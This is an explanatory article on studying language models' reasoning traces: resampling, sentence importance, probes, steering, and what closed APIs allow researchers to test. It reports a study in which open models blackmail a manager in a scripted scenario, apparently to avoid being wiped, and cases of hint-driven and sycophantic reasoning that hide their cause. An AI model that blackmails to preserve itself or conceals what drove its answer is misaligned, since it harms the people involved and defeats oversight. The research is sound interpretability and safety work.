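# What open reasoning traces reveal, and what can be checked in closed models

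## What can be learned from an open reasoning model that a closed one hides?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train models to do this because it improves their answers to hard problems in mathematics, programming and science.

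How a developer releases a model determines what outsiders can learn about its traces. Anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, run it and alter it. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and outsiders can only send it prompts and receive text through an interface, the API. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open only if the developer supplies both downloadable weights and enough code to compute the full probability distribution over outputs for any input.

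The strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while most research on how reasoning works uses open ones. For example, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied a scripted scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. It tested four open-weight models and found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Applying that result to Claude or GPT-6 means either assuming that those models reason in the same way or finding a way to check from outside.

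### How a model produces a trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits would seem to give 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero isn't counted. The model at first worked toward 20.

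It did not plan that trace as a whole and then write it down. At every step a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. With T = 1, a token that scores one point above a rival is 2.7 times as likely as the rival. With T = 0.6, the value in *Thought Anchors*, it is 5.3 times as likely. At some point the model emits a marker that closes the trace, and it then writes its answer by the same procedure, with the whole trace now part of its input. As the programmer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains, the trace is ordinary text between special tokens, and software routes whatever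 falls between them into a separate stream. Providers of closed models withhold that stream.

Because each token is a random draw and every later token depends on it, two runs on the same question can part ways early. One run multiplies five by four and reports 20, while another pauses over the leading digit and reports 19. The chance of an answer is therefore a sum over every trace the model might have written:

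P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible traces, but anyone who can run the model repeatedly can estimate it. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and kept ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single trace from one of these problems shows one route to an answer, but not how often the model takes that route or which steps mattered.

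### What researchers do with the weights

A *rollout* is one sampled continuation of the model's reasoning through to a final answer. If 60 of 100 rollouts on the 66666 problem end in 19, the estimated chance of a right answer is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. *Resampling* means generating many rollouts from the same point in a trace. A researcher might keep the text up to "so that makes 20 bits" and generate 100 continuations from there. If only 30 recover and reach 19, the kept text has lowered the chance of a right answer. The method takes a lot of compute. Traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts at every sentence would mean about 14,000 for a single trace.

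A *prefill* is text that a researcher places at the start of the model's own turn, and the model continues it as if it had written it. Here it could be "The leading 6 needs only three bits". Inserted text is *on-policy* if the model would have written it itself at that point and *off-policy* if not. Macar and colleagues found that off-policy insertions had smaller and less stable effects on a model's decisions. Researchers can also insert text to cut the reasoning short, which is called *forced answering*. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted traces after each sentence and appended "Therefore, the final answer is", which made the model answer at once.

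All of these techniques work on text, but others work on the model's activations. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers, so it produces 48 of these vectors as it reads the first digit of 66666. Each vector has thousands of entries, which a person can't interpret just by reading them.

To read information from activations, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that takes an activation as input and predicts some property. For the running problem, they could record activations from many base-conversion questions at the moment the model writes "20" and train a probe to predict the true number of bits. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes a test of this kind on simpler arithmetic, with 4,000 recorded activations for each layer and token position. If the probe predicted 19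 while the model wrote 20, the model might hold the right answer somewhere without using it, or the probe might have picked up the digits of the question and learned to do the sum itself. A probe that did its own arithmetic should recover the result as accurately as it recovers the numbers that go into it, so *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares the two accuracies. The paper does not conclude that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

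A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, so unlike a probe, it changes the computation. For example, they might take the average activations just before the model writes "Wait", subtract the average activations at ordinary moments, and add the difference as the model settles on 20. If the model then returns to the leading digit and corrects itself, the vector has induced *backtracking*, a step in which the model questions or revises an earlier one. Any study that needs the weights, the activations or the raw stream of tokens is a *white-box analysis*.

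### What a closed interface leaves

Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, nothing. OpenAI and Google also offer only summaries. All three companies give developers encrypted copies of the reasoning. Developers cannot read these copies, but they can send them back so that the model can draw on its earlier reasoning in a later turn.

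| What an outsider wants to do | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw trace | Yes | No: a summary at most |
| Continue from any point in the trace | Yes, with the original text or an edited one | No: the hidden reasoning comes back only in encrypted form |
| Read token probabilities | Yes, for every possible token at every step | Not for the trace; a few APIs give some for the answer |
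| Read activations | Yes | No |
| Alter activations | Yes | No |
| See token counts | Yes, by counting | Yes: OpenAI and Google report reasoning tokens separately, and Anthropic bills them as output |
| Set effort | Where the developer has trained the model to respond to such a setting | Yes, usually in levels such as low, medium and high |

Token probabilities used to be easier to get. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn or superseded, that gives the full distribution or the probability of a token the user chooses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities and the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Recent Claude models also reject any change of temperature. An outsider can still send the 66666 problem 100 times and tally the answers, but can't start those rollouts from a chosen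 sentence. Providers' rules on other kinds of editing vary by model.

The *reasoning-token count* is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the hidden text. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them reasoning, so the user would pay for all 1,186 but see only 162. An outsider can estimate Claude's count by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the billed total.

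An *effort setting* tells the model how much to reason. Ronacher shows that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, the setting is just a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions before the user's question, which the model is trained to follow. Claude's effort level also enters the prompt. The setting is loose guidance, so a model can still reason much more on one question than on another at the same level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and always thinks at the top levels. Outsiders also can't always get a baseline without reasoning. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Google warns that Gemini models may still think at the "minimal" level.

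The behaviour that can be observed in a closed model is also harder to interpret than the same behaviour in an open one. Michaelov and colleagues note that a provider can change the model behind a name, and cite a test of identifying prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The user may also be interacting with a larger system, with hidden instructions, filters and tools around the model, so a change in behaviour need not come from the model. They conclude that closed models rule out the study of internal mechanisms and allow behavioural study of why a model acts as it does "only in principle". That seems right for comparisons between providers or across months, but is probably too strict for comparing two effort settings on one model in one afternoon, when the version and the surrounding system are likely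 to stay the same. Open weights also have limits, since many questions about where a behaviour came from can't be answered without the training data, which developers often withhold.

### From a finding to a check

Nobody outside the company can look inside a closed model for a mechanism, but a mechanism can have effects visible from outside. If a closed model contains a mechanism that white-box work found in an open model, some pattern should appear in its inputs, outputs, token counts or timing. Researchers can look for this pattern, which is the finding's *behavioural signature*.

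In a hypothetical case, probes on an open model show that it settles on its answer to problems like 66666 in the first tenth of the trace, and that the remaining text doesn't change that answer. If a closed model does the same, much of its reasoning on such problems is unnecessary, and a lower effort setting should sharply reduce the token count without changing the answers. A researcher can check whether the answers change by sending the same question 100 times at low effort and 100 times at high effort.

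If the answers stay the same, the researcher learns only a little, because the problem may be easy enough for the model to solve with a short trace. A match with the signature a mechanism predicts is stronger evidence the less likely that match would be without the mechanism. For example, almost any account of these models would predict that harder problems use more reasoning tokens, so observing this lends little support to a particular account. A missing signature can also be evidence against a mechanism, provided the mechanism really does imply that signature and nothing in the provider's system masks it.

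Many findings from open models are never checked in closed ones, sometimes because the API hides what would have to be measured. Macar and colleagues found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in an open model's traces when the prompt contained a hint at the answer. Repeating this count on a closed model would require the raw trace, not a summary written by another model.

Other findings make no distinctive prediction that could be checked in a closed model. Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences in the trace, such as those that set out a plan. This explains a good deal about how the open model works. But a model that kept track of its plan in another way could give the same answers after the same number of tokens, so an outsider could not tell the two apart.

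Other findings would show clearly in what the API returns, but nobody has tested for them. These gaps are the easiest to close, because the work needs only an API account and enough repeated requests to tell a real difference from sampling noise. If a finding depends on data the API doesn't return, the check has to wait until the provider grants access or its own researchers do the work.

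## Which sentences in a reasoning trace change the answer?

A model can often reach the same answer with many sentences of its reasoning trace deleted. Bogdan and colleagues looked for the sentences that matter to the answer, which they call *thought anchors*. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on traces from its larger model, R1. For each of ten mathematics problems, they took one trace with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They split these 20 traces into sentences and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%.

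### Two ways to score a sentence

Earlier studies mostly used forced answering, making the model answer many times just before a sentence and many times just after it. If the two sets of answers differ, the sentence has high *forced-answer importance*.

*Counterfactual importance* lets the model go on reasoning instead. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts that continue from a sentence, and another 100 from the point just before it, where the model had to write something new. The new sentence often means much the same as the old one, and such a rollout reveals little about whether the trace needed that sentence. They therefore measured the similarity of the two sentences with a separate language model and kept only the rollouts whose new sentence differed enough in meaning. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution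 is from another:

importance(S) = Σₐ P(a) ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

Q(a) is the share of rollouts that contain sentence S and end in answer a, out of all rollouts that contain S. P(a) is the same share among rollouts in which a sentence with a different meaning replaces S.

In the trace on 66666, the model first gets 20 bits, then wonders whether a leading zero might affect the count. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits that needs. Suppose that 80 of the 100 rollouts with sentence 13 reach the right answer, 19, and the rest give 20. Of the 100 rollouts without it, suppose 40 open with another proposal to convert to decimal, so the researchers discard them. Of the remaining 60, 18 reach 19 and 42 give 20. Then Q is 0.8 and 0.2, P is 0.3 and 0.7, and

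importance = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

If the researchers had kept the 40 discarded rollouts, and 32 of them had reached 19, P would have been 0.5 and 0.5, and the score only 0.22. A sentence that makes no difference scores zero. The score is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it to the correct answer.

These numbers are invented, but sentence 13 did have the highest counterfactual importance in the real trace. The chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped. Bogdan and colleagues print five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. In two of them, the model proposes converting the whole number, and those rollouts reached the right answer, 19. In another, it notes that the first digit is 0110 in binary. That fact explains the right answer, but the rollout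 still reached a wrong one.

Forced answering misses this turning point. Just after sentence 13, the model has a better plan but hasn't converted anything, so it has no basis for a new answer if it must answer immediately. This pattern also appears across the 20 traces. Calculations have the highest forced-answer importance because each one brings the model closer to a number it can report, while plans and expressions of uncertainty have the highest counterfactual importance. Once the model has decided to convert 66666 to decimal, it will multiply 6 by 65,536 sooner or later, so if that line is deleted, the model just writes it again.

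The low counterfactual scores for calculations rest on less data. When a calculation is deleted, the model usually writes a similar one in its place, so the filter discards more of the rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten remain. They also used only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Something during the reasoning has to decide the outcome on such problems, so influential sentences are probably more common there than in ordinary use.

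### Signs of importance inside the model

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for the same sentences in the model's internals. A language model draws on earlier text through *attention heads*, components that give each earlier token a weight and pass on information from it in proportion to that weight. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 of them. For each head, the researchers computed how much attention every sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, called *receiver heads*, concentrate it on a few sentences.

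This concentration seems to be a stable property of particular heads. The researchers scored each head's concentration separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of scores correlated at r = .67. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60, compared with .45 for randomly chosen heads. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention. But self-checks have low counterfactual importance, so a sentence can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer much.

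Switching off 512 receiver heads cut the model's accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads, matched as far as possible by layer, cut it to 37%. Switching off 256 heads instead left a gap of only four percentage points. Receiver heads appear to matter somewhat more, but the model doesn't depend on a small set of them.

A second internal method, *attention suppression*, finds direct links between sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the token probabilities in each later sentence change. On 66666, it connects sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the answer of 20, to sentence 43, which states that the decimal route gives 19. It also connects sentence 43 to sentence 65, a question about why the two answers differ. One weakness is that the model never runs with attention blocked this way in normal operation.

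Both internal methods agree only loosely with resampling. A sentence's receiver-head score correlates at .22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling. For attention suppression, the correlation is .20, rising to .34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The correlations are positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they mean that two rankings share only about 4% to 12% of their variation. Sampling noise explains some of the weak agreement, but attention alone is still a poor guide to which sentences change the answer.

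### When a deleted idea comes back

A model can still make the same point later in its reasoning after one sentence is deleted. To account for this, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, ICLR 2026) delete a sentence, resample, and search the new text for anything with a similar meaning. If they find a match, they delete it and resample from there. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

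Macar and colleagues applied this to the blackmail scenario, in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that a manager, Kyle, will wipe the assistant at five o'clock and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence. The stricter version varied by type and was highest for sentences that planned the threatening email.

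Statements about self-preservation, such as one that puts survival before other ethical considerations, disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Their importance scores were between 0.001 and 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes, a score of 0.002 would correspond to about the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance of blackmail. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect.

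Self-preservation may still play a part in the behaviour. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails describe the coming wipe. Both remain when a researcher deletes a sentence from the trace, and the model could respond to them without restating the motive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive.

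### Why edits by hand can mislead

A quicker way to test a sentence is to write one and insert it into the trace. Macar and colleagues compared such off-policy edits with on-policy ones at the same points in the trace. For the off-policy edits, they inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy edits, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and picked one that expressed the intended meaning.

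The on-policy sentences sometimes eliminated blackmail, while the off-policy ones barely changed its rate on average. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 25% of cases, compared with 11% for resampled ones. The figure was 28% for sentences taken from the same model's other traces, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. A sentence is more likely to have no effect if it doesn't fit what the model was doing at that moment.

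Models can also recover from changes to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open-weight models at five points, inserting false mathematical facts, wrong steps, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. Larger models recovered better, and early alterations did more harm. The test used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes recovery easier. Still, a handwritten edit may have no effect because the model corrected it, even if the original sentence was important.

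The advantage of on-policy text is less clear in mathematics, where Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences had no local effect in 32% of cases, compared with 9% for handwritten ones. The average effect of resampled sentences was still slightly larger. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Their case against handwritten edits is therefore strongest for decisions such as blackmail.

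### Gradual and sudden influence

Some influences on an answer never appear in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a prompt with no hint, adding one more sentence each time, and generated 100 rollouts from each point.

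The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. If they are right, a reader looking for the one false statement in such a trace may not find it.

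Other studies find sharper changes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that 87% of traces in which a model wrongly agreed with a user contained at least one high-importance sentence, compared with 13% of correct traces. These sentences were most common in the first 5% to 15% of the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer at the end of every step, and found that this leaning often settled in a single step.

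Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies measure. Scalena and colleagues measure what the model would answer at the current point in the trace, a method close to forced answering. That answer can change suddenly when a calculation finishes. Resampling estimates the answer the model will eventually reach, which can shift well before the calculation is done. But this difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns using resampling. A small reasoning model approached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

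Resampling also distinguishes sentences that cause an outcome from those that only accompany it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, decide whether to interview job applicants. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself has a minuscule effect because the earlier text has already determined the outcome. Other sentences had larger effects. For one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points, while for another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

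### Do the findings hold for other models?

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and plans and expressions of uncertainty again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head method to a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series and found that many of the highlighted sentences were plans or reflections. This supports the attention result but does not test whether the sentences change the answer. The blackmail study applied resampling to much larger models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The 2026 follow-ups on mathematics described below used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

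One of these follow-ups, by Du and colleagues, partly disagrees with *Thought Anchors*. They define a step's importance as its *advantage*, the change it makes to the chance of a given final answer. They estimated this with 50 rollouts per step and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points, which few steps did. In correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on, expressions of uncertainty were among the types most often consequential, as Bogdan and colleagues would expect, but so were calculations. This may be because a model this small often gets its arithmetic wrong, so a correct calculation makes the right answer noticeably more likely. The difference may also arise because Du and colleagues divided traces at paragraph breaks, and a paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out.

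They also found that a step's wording is a weak guide to its importance. In one geometry trace, the model writes twice, in almost the same words, that it may have made a mistake. One of these steps left the probability of its final answer unchanged, while the other led it to a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps beat a simple baseline but scored far below the maximum possible given the noise in the data.

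Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They deleted as many steps as they could while the model, made to answer immediately, still gave the right answer. On average, between 18% and 31% of the steps were enough. Probes on the model's activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, reached 60% at most. When each step was encoded without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues therefore criticise methods that encode steps in isolation, including *Thought Anchors*. The criticism applies to the filter *Thought Anchors* uses to compare sentences by meaning, but not to its rollouts, which include all the preceding text.

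Their attempt to sort the essential steps by function was inconclusive. Deleting steps in random order left a set almost as small, between 22% and 33%. This suggests that many different sets of steps can support the same answer. If so, a sentence's importance depends partly on which others remain.

### Is the sentence the right unit?

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several functions. In the 100 traces examined in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), splitting by sentence raised the share of segments with a single function from 73% to 89%, but produced 63% more segments to label. The compute needed for resampling would grow in the same way, since every extra segment needs its own rollouts.

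A sentence can also be too large a unit for locating what changed the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5 at individual tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). On one question about an actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the 34th token of the response, after which nearly all continuations gave a wrong name. In other responses the decisive token was a punctuation mark or a choice between "that" and "who". Researchers who score whole sentences would find that the sentence mattered but could easily misjudge why.

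Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present AttriCoT, which lets the user choose the unit. It removes each unit in turn and measures how much less probable the rest of the existing trace becomes. It needs no new rollouts, so it takes much less compute than resampling. It identified influential units better than the attention-suppression method of *Thought Anchors* in nearly every combination of four models and five datasets. The test probably favours AttriCoT, because the test also removes units and records the drop in probability. AttriCoT explains only the existing trace, and can't show what the model would have written without a given unit.

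### What is left for a closed model

Bogdan and colleagues describe resampling as a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's weights or activations. It still requires the raw trace and the ability to continue it from any sentence. Wei and colleagues also call AttriCoT a black-box method, though it needs the trace and its token probabilities. Closed reasoning models provide none of these, whether or not they allow users to insert text elsewhere. Bigelow and colleagues could study GPT-3.5, a closed model, because it wrote its reasoning in the visible response. Its API also provided the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them continue the response from any point.

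That leaves an outsider with the tally of answers from repeated runs. None of these papers derives what such a tally can reveal about individual sentences, but it follows from the definitions. Let V₀ be the chance that the model will answer 19 before it has written anything, and Vₜ the chance after t sentences. At every point, the current chance is the average of the chances that might come next. Once the model has answered, V is either 1 or 0. It follows that the squared changes along a trace have a fixed expected total:

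E[ (V₁ − V₀)² + (V₂ − V₁)² + … ] = V₀ (1 − V₀)

If half of the runs end in 19, the squared changes in the chance of that answer add up to 0.25 on average. A single sentence could produce this total by moving the chance from 0.5 to 0 or 1. Many small changes could produce it too: if each sentence moves the chance up or down by 0.1, it takes 25 sentences on average to reach 0 or 1, and 25 × 0.01 is 0.25. Both cases give the same answers in the same proportions, so the final answers from repeated runs cannot show whether there is a decisive sentence or where it is.

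The spread of answers does limit how often a sentence can greatly change the chance of an answer. If 99% of runs agree, the total is about 0.01, so a sentence that moves the chance by 0.5 or more can occur at most about once in 25 traces. This fits what Du and colleagues found, which was at least one consequential step in almost every response to hard competition problems and in fewer responses to easy ones. But even if every run agreed, some sentences could still be necessary, because a model might write the same crucial sentence each time. A researcher would have to remove that sentence to discover that the answer depends on it.

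Token counts could add a little evidence. If a closed model sometimes stops at five times four and sometimes goes on to convert 66666 to decimal, its runs that end in 19 should use more reasoning tokens on average than its runs that end in 20. This prediction is inferred from the open model's trace and is not a published one. A difference in length would be consistent with either a turning point like sentence 13 or many small checks.

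An outsider can also change the prompt. Adding the professor's hint and counting the answers would show whether the hint changes a closed model's answers, though not whether its influence builds up gradually. Removing the planned wipe from the emails would show whether the threat of shutdown contributes to blackmail, but not whether the model's own statements about survival contribute. Macar and colleagues could answer that question only by deleting those statements from the trace.

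## Which edits to a model's reasoning do closed APIs permit?

Resampling a sentence in a closed model's trace requires an API that accepts edited reasoning. As of late 2026, developers cannot edit the encrypted reasoning they send back to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google also encrypts its models' reasoning. Outsiders can still give a closed model text to reason from, but where they put that text affects what the experiment measures.

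### Three places to put a sentence

With an open-weight model, a researcher can test how the sentence "The leading 6 needs only three bits" affects a model working on 66666 by prefilling that sentence in the *reasoning channel*, the stream that holds the trace.

Prefilling the visible answer puts the inserted sentence at the start of the reply, too late to affect any reasoning in the trace. If reasoning is off, the model either answers right after the sentence or works through the problem in the reply.

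Pasting puts the sentence in the user's message. The model treats it as another person's writing, then generates a new hidden trace before it answers. The researcher can't control that trace, which may repeat the sentence, contradict it or not mention it.

| Where the text goes | Open-weight models | Closed models, late 2026 | What an experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the reasoning channel | Yes | No documented way | How a sentence changes the rest of the model's own reasoning |
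| Start of the visible answer | Yes | Older Claude models with thinking off; newer ones reject it | Answers given without hidden reasoning, and continuations of reasoning written in the reply |
| The user's message | Yes | Yes | How the model uses, checks or follows reasoning from someone else |

### Prefill on Claude

In 2025, Anthropic recommended that developers use prefill, which means writing the start of Claude's reply themselves. An opening brace, for example, made Claude skip the introduction and output structured data. Prefill worked only with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the reasoning mode, switched off. A handwritten opening would also have broken another rule, described in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. When a developer sets a fixed thinking budget, the last assistant turn in the request must begin with a thinking block, the unit in which the API returns reasoning.

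Anthropic then dropped prefill from its newer models, whether or not thinking is turned on. The *Claude Platform release notes* for 5 February 2026 state that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support it, but give no reason. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if prefill is used, and Anthropic advises developers to use the system prompt instead, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Prefill can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026. Anthropic lists this among the changes that can break code written for Haiku 4.5.

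Researchers can do true resampling on an older model such as Haiku 4.5 while it remains available. They could turn thinking off, ask the model to reason step by step in its reply, cut the reply off at a chosen sentence, and use the truncated text as a prefill to sample 100 continuations. Bigelow and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3.5. The results would show which sentences matter when the model reasons in its visible reply, but its hidden traces might work differently.

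OpenAI's API also lets developers supply earlier assistant messages, so a researcher could invent a previous answer for the model. One of OpenAI's example requests includes a progress note and a final answer, both in the assistant's role, followed by a new user message. But the model treats the supplied answer as a finished turn and starts a new response, so this is closer to pasting in text than to continuing a trace.

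### Encrypted reasoning and the 2026 rules

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary of it and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 19 February 2026, but researchers can apply for continued access to retired models.

On current models, the thinking block has a field for readable text and a signature that contains the encrypted copy of the reasoning. Developers must send the block back unchanged. Anthropic notes that if the API returned an empty text field and a developer adds text to it, the server ignores the addition and restores the original reasoning from the signature.

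In September 2026, Anthropic also began to restrict changes to the text around a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API ties each block to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed when a developer sends the block back, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it. Developers can still add new messages at the end. This check started with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. For that model and for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it covers every account.

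Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In a notice to developers, it says that altering earlier turns is a common technique in large, unauthorised distillation campaigns. It argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic accepts that such edits also have legitimate uses. It applied the check to new accounts first because it sees most of the abuse there.

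OpenAI has a similar rule, for the same stated reason. From GPT-6.2 on, its API removes a reasoning item if the developer inserts or edits anything before it, such as the result of an earlier tool call. The request still goes through, and the response can report what the API removed and why. OpenAI's check is looser in that deleting a whole item does not trigger it.

These rules prevent a useful experiment in which a researcher keeps a model's hidden reasoning about 66666, changes the number in the question to 16666, and checks whether the next answer follows the old reasoning or the new number. The newest models from both companies would no longer receive the reasoning.

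### Removing a whole trace

Developers can still remove earlier reasoning. On some OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a setting controls whether the model receives its reasoning from earlier turns along with the visible conversation. With Claude, developers can leave out earlier thinking blocks.

Going by the two companies' documentation, this allows an experiment that neither of them proposes. A researcher could ask a model a hard question, then ask it to check its answer, running the second request 100 times with the first trace available and 100 times without it. The visible text would be identical in both conditions, so a difference in the second answers would come from the hidden reasoning. Because the experiment removes the whole trace, it can't show which sentence caused the difference. The model also reasons again in the second turn and may recreate what the researcher removed.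 Anthropic warns that dropping thinking blocks can greatly increase the number of output tokens, presumably because Claude repeats some of the work.

Reasoning can also pass from one model to another. When a conversation moves from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, Fable can read Haiku's thinking blocks, but the API drops Fable's blocks when a conversation moves to Haiku. OpenAI likewise keeps reasoning when a conversation moves to a more capable model in the same family. A researcher could therefore test whether a stronger closed model repeats the mistakes in a weaker one's hidden trace.

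Tool calls let a researcher insert text partway through a model's reasoning. Claude and GPT models can reason, call a tool such as a calculator, and reason again once they have the result. A researcher who runs the calculator could have it return a false answer, such as 20 for the number of bits in 66666. The model would receive this answer marked as a tool result, so the test would show how much the model relies on its tools, which may differ from how much it relies on its own earlier sentences.

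### A wrong start for open and closed models

One study, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), has tried to give closed models a false start to their reasoning. It tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on simple visual questions, such as how many chairs are in a picture or whether a lamp is above a table.

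The main open models Zhao and colleagues tested were five reasoning models. Other groups had built them from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Zhao and colleagues began each model's reasoning with a false observation, such as that the image shows five chairs, and had the model continue. In a separate condition, they left the reasoning alone and put a false caption before the question.

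Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. In two of the models, the false start cut the probability of the correct option almost to zero. Adding "But I think" after the false start restored much of that probability, so the models had not lost the ability to find the right answer. Some models' reasoning ended by endorsing the false observation, but they still gave the correct answer.

The closed models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy than the open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least. Their written reasoning matched their answers much more often than the open models' did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from a weakness in how developers currently train open models, not from the task itself.

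Zhao and colleagues could not write into the closed models' reasoning channel. They instead prompted the model to put its thinking between tags in its reply, gave it the false observation, and insisted that it continue from there. They say this only approximates the test on open models, though they found that it reliably made the models start from the intended line.

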